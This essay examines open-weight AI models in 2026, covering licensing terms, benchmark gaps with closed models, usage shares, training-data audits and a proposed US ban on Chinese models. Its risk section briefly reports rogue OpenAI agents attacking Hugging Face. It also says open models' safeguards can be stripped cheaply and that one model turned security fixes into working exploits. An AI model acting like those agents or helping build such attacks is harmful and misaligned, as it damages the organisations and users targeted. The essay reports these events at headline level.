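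According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. O'Grady noted in September that it had not done so. Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. The licence is therefore not open source, and Meta did not claim that it was. The announcement uses the term "open-weight", which avoids the misuse of "open source" that O'Grady had criticised in the case of Llama. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

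Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3. The K2 licence, which the company called "modified MIT", added only the condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

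The K3 licence protects Moonshot's own sales of access to the model. Moonshot was also the only seller for eleven days in July, between launching K3 on its own platform on the 16th and releasing the weights on the 27th. Seven providers then offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot. The licence may therefore have prevented a price war, though similar running costs could also explain the matching prices. Willison also credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

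Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing its models openly. It had released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, then offered its Qwen 3.7 generation only through its own cloud, according to OpenUK. With Qwen 3.8-Max, it released a version with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0, but RedMonk reports that the licence for the version with 2.4 trillion weights restricts commercial use. Alibaba therefore gives away the version that a company can run for itself and restricts the one that competing clouds would want to sell, as one would expect of a company with its own cloud business.

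| Model | Licence | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Muse Model License | "Limited commercial terms" |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Moonshot's own | Companies selling hosted models need an agreement above $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 27 billion weights (Alibaba, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None |
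| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights (Alibaba, 2026) | Restrictive | Limits on commercial use |

O'Grady's economic account fits Moonshot and Alibaba better than Meta. Meta's advertising business could have paid for open weights in April 2026 as it had in 2023, so that subsidy does not explain why Meta stopped releasing them and then started again. O'Grady also thinks delays in releasing weights once came from safety reviews but are now more likely to have commercial causes. He found that Chinese developers typically took 10 to 14 days to release weights, while American developers often took a hundred or more, if they released them at all. These figures fit a commercial motive but do not rule out others. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because releasing weights carries its own risks.

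O'Grady's fear in 2023 that restrictions would keep growing has come true only partly. Moonshot's terms became stricter, and Mistral used the name "modified MIT" for an even harsher licence. That licence, which covers Devstral 2 and which Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (2026), gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. But Google moved to Apache 2.0, and so did Meta for its small model. Competition may partly explain these moves. Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could now choose good models without such terms.

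### Limits on distillation

Companies that sell access to a model also worry about distillation, which lets a rival avoid part of the cost of developing its own model. O'Grady says this fear is at least part of why American companies are reluctant to release weights. Copyright may not prevent distillation, so the companies rely on contract terms.

The Llama 2 licence barred anyone from using the model or its outputs to "improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and models derived from it. The Open Source Definition forbids use restrictions of this kind. By Llama 4, Meta allowed the practice, but anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs had to give it a name beginning with "Llama", which gave Meta free advertising.

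Moonshot's rules depend on how a customer gets the model. Databricks, which offers Moonshot's Kimi models on its data platform, has terms that forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to train anything that competes with them. Those terms apply to the hosted service, not to downloaded weights. A ban is easier to enforce on a hosted service because the provider can watch for suspicious volumes of questions. The developer can't see what people do with the outputs once they run the weights on their own machines.

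### Licences on Hugging Face

The disputes over Llama and Kimi concern a few famous models, but in May 2026 O'Grady scanned the licence information of about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost 70% had no licence. More than two thirds of those with a licence had one that the OSI approves, but these were only about a fifth of all the models, or roughly 600,000. Apache 2.0 was the most common, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT.

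O'Grady was pleased that developers who chose a licence mostly chose one with a clear definition. He also warned that the labels could be wrong. Some developers wrongly put an Apache licence on models trained using Llama, and the scan counts these models as open source. Licences called "modified MIT" usually appear under "other", but some may have been counted as MIT. So the true share of models that are free to use is probably below a fifth. The scan also counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a model with millions of users.

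Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University mentored by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), studied a question closer to open-washing. He collected about 20,000 models tagged "open" or "open source" on Hugging Face. According to the OSI's summary of his talk, he reported that nearly 60% of models labelled "open" had no licence, while about 23% had Apache 2.0. He thought his sample was a tenth of the site, but it was less than 1% of the number of models O'Grady counted seven months later. He also warned that his search had picked up some models that did not belong.

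The two studies agree that the most common problem is a missing licence. Toscano could not tell whether developers left it out deliberately, but with so many individuals involved, carelessness seems more likely than a marketing plan. The large companies matter more than their number of models suggests, because most developers build on existing models. Toscano found that about 2.5% of all models on the site were based on Qwen alone. He also found more custom licences that use open-source language to grant the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and then restrict them. Some, including DeepSeek's and Grok's, refer to a separate acceptable-use policy that the company can change later.

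## What developers need from open models

O'Grady acknowledges that most developers do not care about licences. In RedMonk's 2023 essay, he writes that they never have, and that many choose a licence for their own work by copying a project they admire. In *Open Source Discussion Archetypes*, O'Grady (2025) compares their interest in what counts as open source to an audience's interest in the legal warnings on a company's slides.

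O'Grady denies that developers' indifference makes definitions unimportant. He replied to Asay that the Open Source Definition (OSD) spares developers from having to check. He writes that dismissing the definition because developers don't care about it is like dismissing climate change because citizens don't care about it.

One of the hosts of The Changelog objected that developers have always had to check licences. Some companies refuse code under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changes on the same terms. O'Grady answered that copyleft concerns what developers do with the code, which they know, whereas a use restriction concerns who they work for. A programmer at a start-up may not know its revenue, for example. Early in his own career, O'Grady was building a system that let doctors view medical scans at home, and after a long search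 he found a plug-in that could display them. Management asked about the licence, which he had not considered, and the company had to find a different plug-in.

He had asked for something that worked, but he depended on terms that let his employer ship it. He ignored a licence that did not protect him, which suggests that the OSD is not the only cause of developers' indifference. The many unlicensed models on Hugging Face are further evidence, because people publish and use them without the OSD's protection. O'Grady's essay gives a second cause, which is that employers pay developers to solve the problem in front of them. This helps O'Grady's case. If developers are careless because of the nature of the job, they won't start checking licences when the OSD's protection weakens, as they would if that protection were the only cause. They won't notice a licence problem until a lawyer finds it.

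### Control, cost and size

In RedMonk's January 2025 post on DeepSeek, O'Grady wrote that an AI system is most useful to a company when it can read the company's internal data, but that most companies had been unwilling to give an outside provider that access at scale. Companies commonly tried an idea on a public model and then moved to a privately hosted one. He also wrote that the cost had shocked companies, and that many had turned to small models for narrow tasks because these were cheaper and easier to train.

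The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has the opposite sympathies but produced a similar list. Its joint report with the House's select committee on China warns American companies against Chinese open-weight models, and attributes the models' spread to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. It does not list licences among the reasons. But the foreword notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and warns that a model that is cheap to adopt can become expensive once a company depends on it.

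A company can keep control without owning the hardware. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers that keep its data separate. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them. The hosting company Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. The figure comes from a company selling the service, but it suggests that many companies want a choice of host and the right to fine-tune more than they want their own machines.

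The savings can be large. RedMonk put the cost of Kimi K3 at about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third that of its Fable 5. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests on to many models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens and accounted for less than 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of the spending. The average Anthropic token therefore cost roughly 14 times as much, although customers probably sent Anthropic the harder work. The price difference matters most for agents, which may call a model 20 or 50 times to finish one task.

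Small models have improved quickly. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version scored 15% in July 2023, and IBM's 8-billion-weight Granite scored 93% in May 2026. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. O'Grady found small models very competitive in specialised fields but behind on general tests.

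### The May 2026 benchmark study

For RedMonk's study of open and closed models, O'Grady chose six benchmarks with published scores for many models over a reasonable period. They range from school mathematics to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The survey included 42 American models, 64% closed, and 17 Chinese ones, all open in some form. He measured how long an open model took to match a closed one.

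| Closed model | Benchmark | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MMLU (general knowledge) | Qwen | 18 months |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval (programming) and MATH | Llama | 13 months |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | Llama | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | DeepSeek | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax | 1 month |

O'Grady concluded that closed models lead and that open ones follow at intervals that seem to be shrinking. He called benchmarks the "least worst" measure available, but warned that models may have trained on the questions, that developers mostly report their own scores and run the tests in different ways, and that six text-only tests cannot represent real work. He also needed tests with a history, which ruled out the newest and hardest ones.

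The time open models take to catch up with closed ones has not shrunk as steadily as the table implies. O'Grady's own account of the charts includes slower cases. After Google's Gemini jumped ahead on GPQA Diamond in 2025, open models took almost a year to close the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, closed models made all the progress between May 2025 and early 2026.

O'Grady also found "effectively no advantage" in performance for models with restrictive licences. IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion weights and a standard licence, matched the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on HumanEval. The restricted models in the study were mostly Llamas, so the finding is largely a comparison between Meta and its rivals. In May, a developer could insist on a standard licence without losing performance, but by September that was no longer clearly true. O'Grady singled out the open-weight models Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max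 and GLM 5.3 for their advances that summer, and both K3 and the largest Qwen 3.8-Max have restrictive licences.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not release all their best models.

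Epoch had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap was not closing on this measure. The two results differ partly because O'Grady counts a closed model as matched when any open model reaches its score on one test. His method suits a developer with a single task, who can use MiniMax for code or DeepSeek for science. Epoch's index is a better guide for someone who wants one model for everything.

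Other estimates vary with the skill tested. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and a somewhat longer gap on extended simulated attacks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

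| Measure | When | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks (RedMonk) | May 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| Combined index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks (Clark) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
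| Cybersecurity index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

By September O'Grady thought the size of the gap mattered less than whether open models were "good enough". He set the threshold at the level Anthropic's Opus reached in November 2025, when he felt models became massively more useful. He wrote that open-weight models had crossed it the following summer, or in April on a looser definition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues agree in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, and say that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work.

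The weakness of a fixed threshold is that customers' expectations rise as the best models improve. O'Grady reports that K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on the Vals Index, a set of more practical tasks on which Opus 5 came first. Vercel's customers gave Anthropic 61% of their spending even though much cheaper models were available, so they evidently did not consider those models good enough for much of their work.

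### Why usage figures differ

Published figures for the open models' share of use in 2026 run from 4% to 69%.

| Source | What it measures | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, in the Open Source Initiative's summary | Tokens | 20% |
| Mozilla, in the same summary | Revenue | 4% |
| Vercel, June (Constellation Research) | Tokens | 29% |
| Vercel, 22 August (Constellation Research) | Tokens | 62% |
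| OpenRouter, about August (RedMonk) | Business customers' tokens, Chinese open-weight models only | 63% |
| OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 (Tunguz, 2026) | Tokens for models identified by name | 69.1% |

Revenue shares are low because open models are cheap. The figures also vary by date, and open models' share on Vercel was only 11% in April. The largest difference is in who the figures cover. Vercel and OpenRouter serve developers who want to switch between models, and the heaviest users on Vercel use an average of 35 models. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that open models are still a fraction of all AI use. The Vercel and OpenRouter figures also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, which lowers open models' measured share.

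theCUBE Research found that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. Very large models like K3 attract most of the attention despite their small share of downloads. The gateway figures show that developers who can easily switch models often choose open ones, and that they did so much more by August than in April.

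### What training data is good for

In RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, O'Grady claims that at most two or three organisations could rebuild a large model from its data. That count is too low for the leading open models. Epoch AI's estimates show that at least seven organisations have trained models using more than 4 × 10^24 operations, about as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 took: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, the maker of GLM. Three months after the claim, O'Grady reported that DeepSeek had trained V3, a model some 40% larger than Llama 3.1, in about 9% of the processor hours Llama 3.1 took. His count is more plausible for the very largest closed models. Almost no developers work for an organisation that could rebuild a leading model, and this would be true even if there were twenty such organisations.

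The bigger problem is that O'Grady treats rebuilding a model as the main use of its training data. People can also use the data to check a model's answers. In 2025 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of its OLMo models and searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match it word for word. Within seconds, and without training a model, a user can see the documents containing those passages and check whether a claim appeared on a reliable page or an apparently original phrase was copied. However, a match does not prove that the document caused the answer, and the search misses paraphrases.

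Pythia is a set of 16 models from the research group EleutherAI, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them on public data in a known order and published 154 snapshots of each. Its researchers could therefore count how often a term appeared in the data and compare that with a model's accuracy. The larger models did better on arithmetic and trivia questions whose terms appeared more often. In another experiment, the researchers replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in roughly the last fifth of the data or less and repeated only that part of the training, which reduced measured gender bias. Experiments like this require far less training than rebuilding a model, but they need the snapshots as well as the data.

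Few developers will ever audit a model's training data, but they could still benefit from audits by others. O'Grady made the same point about licences in his reply to Asay, where he argued that developers who never read them benefit from the people who do. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so an audit of one of them would be relevant to many users. The House report warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, and access to the training data would give auditors another place to look for such differences. For now, the models that offer this access do not compete with frontier models, so developers have to choose between the two.

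### Risk and the proposed ban

In RedMonk's September post, O'Grady acknowledges that open-weight models could cut the cost of creating malware to nothing, though he thinks fears about biological and nuclear weapons may be somewhat overstated, given the practical obstacles to building them. He adds that defenders need these models too. When rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM to defend itself. He also doubts that restrictions can work, because weights can't be recalled once they are released.

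The safety case starts from the same fact. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. By contrast, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, the company switched them off worldwide. Businesses may see that as a reason to prefer weights nobody can switch off, but a hosted model can also be withdrawn if it proves dangerous. O'Grady's genie argument is a reason not to try to restrict weights that are already public. It does not help a developer decide whether to release the next model and, if anything, is a reason to take more care before release.

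The danger had also grown by the autumn. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee says anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM had helped Hugging Face defend itself, so O'Grady is right that the same models serve both attackers and defenders. But attackers have the advantage while users wait for a fix. Closed labs could also meet some of the defenders' need by giving vetted security teams access to models with fewer safeguards.

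American officials have worried about dependence on China and the copying of American models. In late July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. An association of start-ups objected within two days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter against restrictions on open models. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and the letter had 235 signatories by the end of the week. O'Grady took this support as proof that the market demands open weights, although many signatories sell the chips, servers and cloud services that open models run on.

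The ban did not happen. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had already held back in June from blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, to avoid friction with Beijing. By 18 November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company and were instead considering a rule requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House report, published two days after news of the disclosure plan, likewise recommends building an American alternative.

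Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models, in a report that Slashdot reposted. He is right about the files, which anyone can copy and rename, but a ban could still limit business use because large companies have lawyers and would mostly comply. Attackers would ignore it. A ban would therefore take cheap models away from the developers O'Grady speaks for and do little about cyberattacks, which are the strongest part of the safety case.
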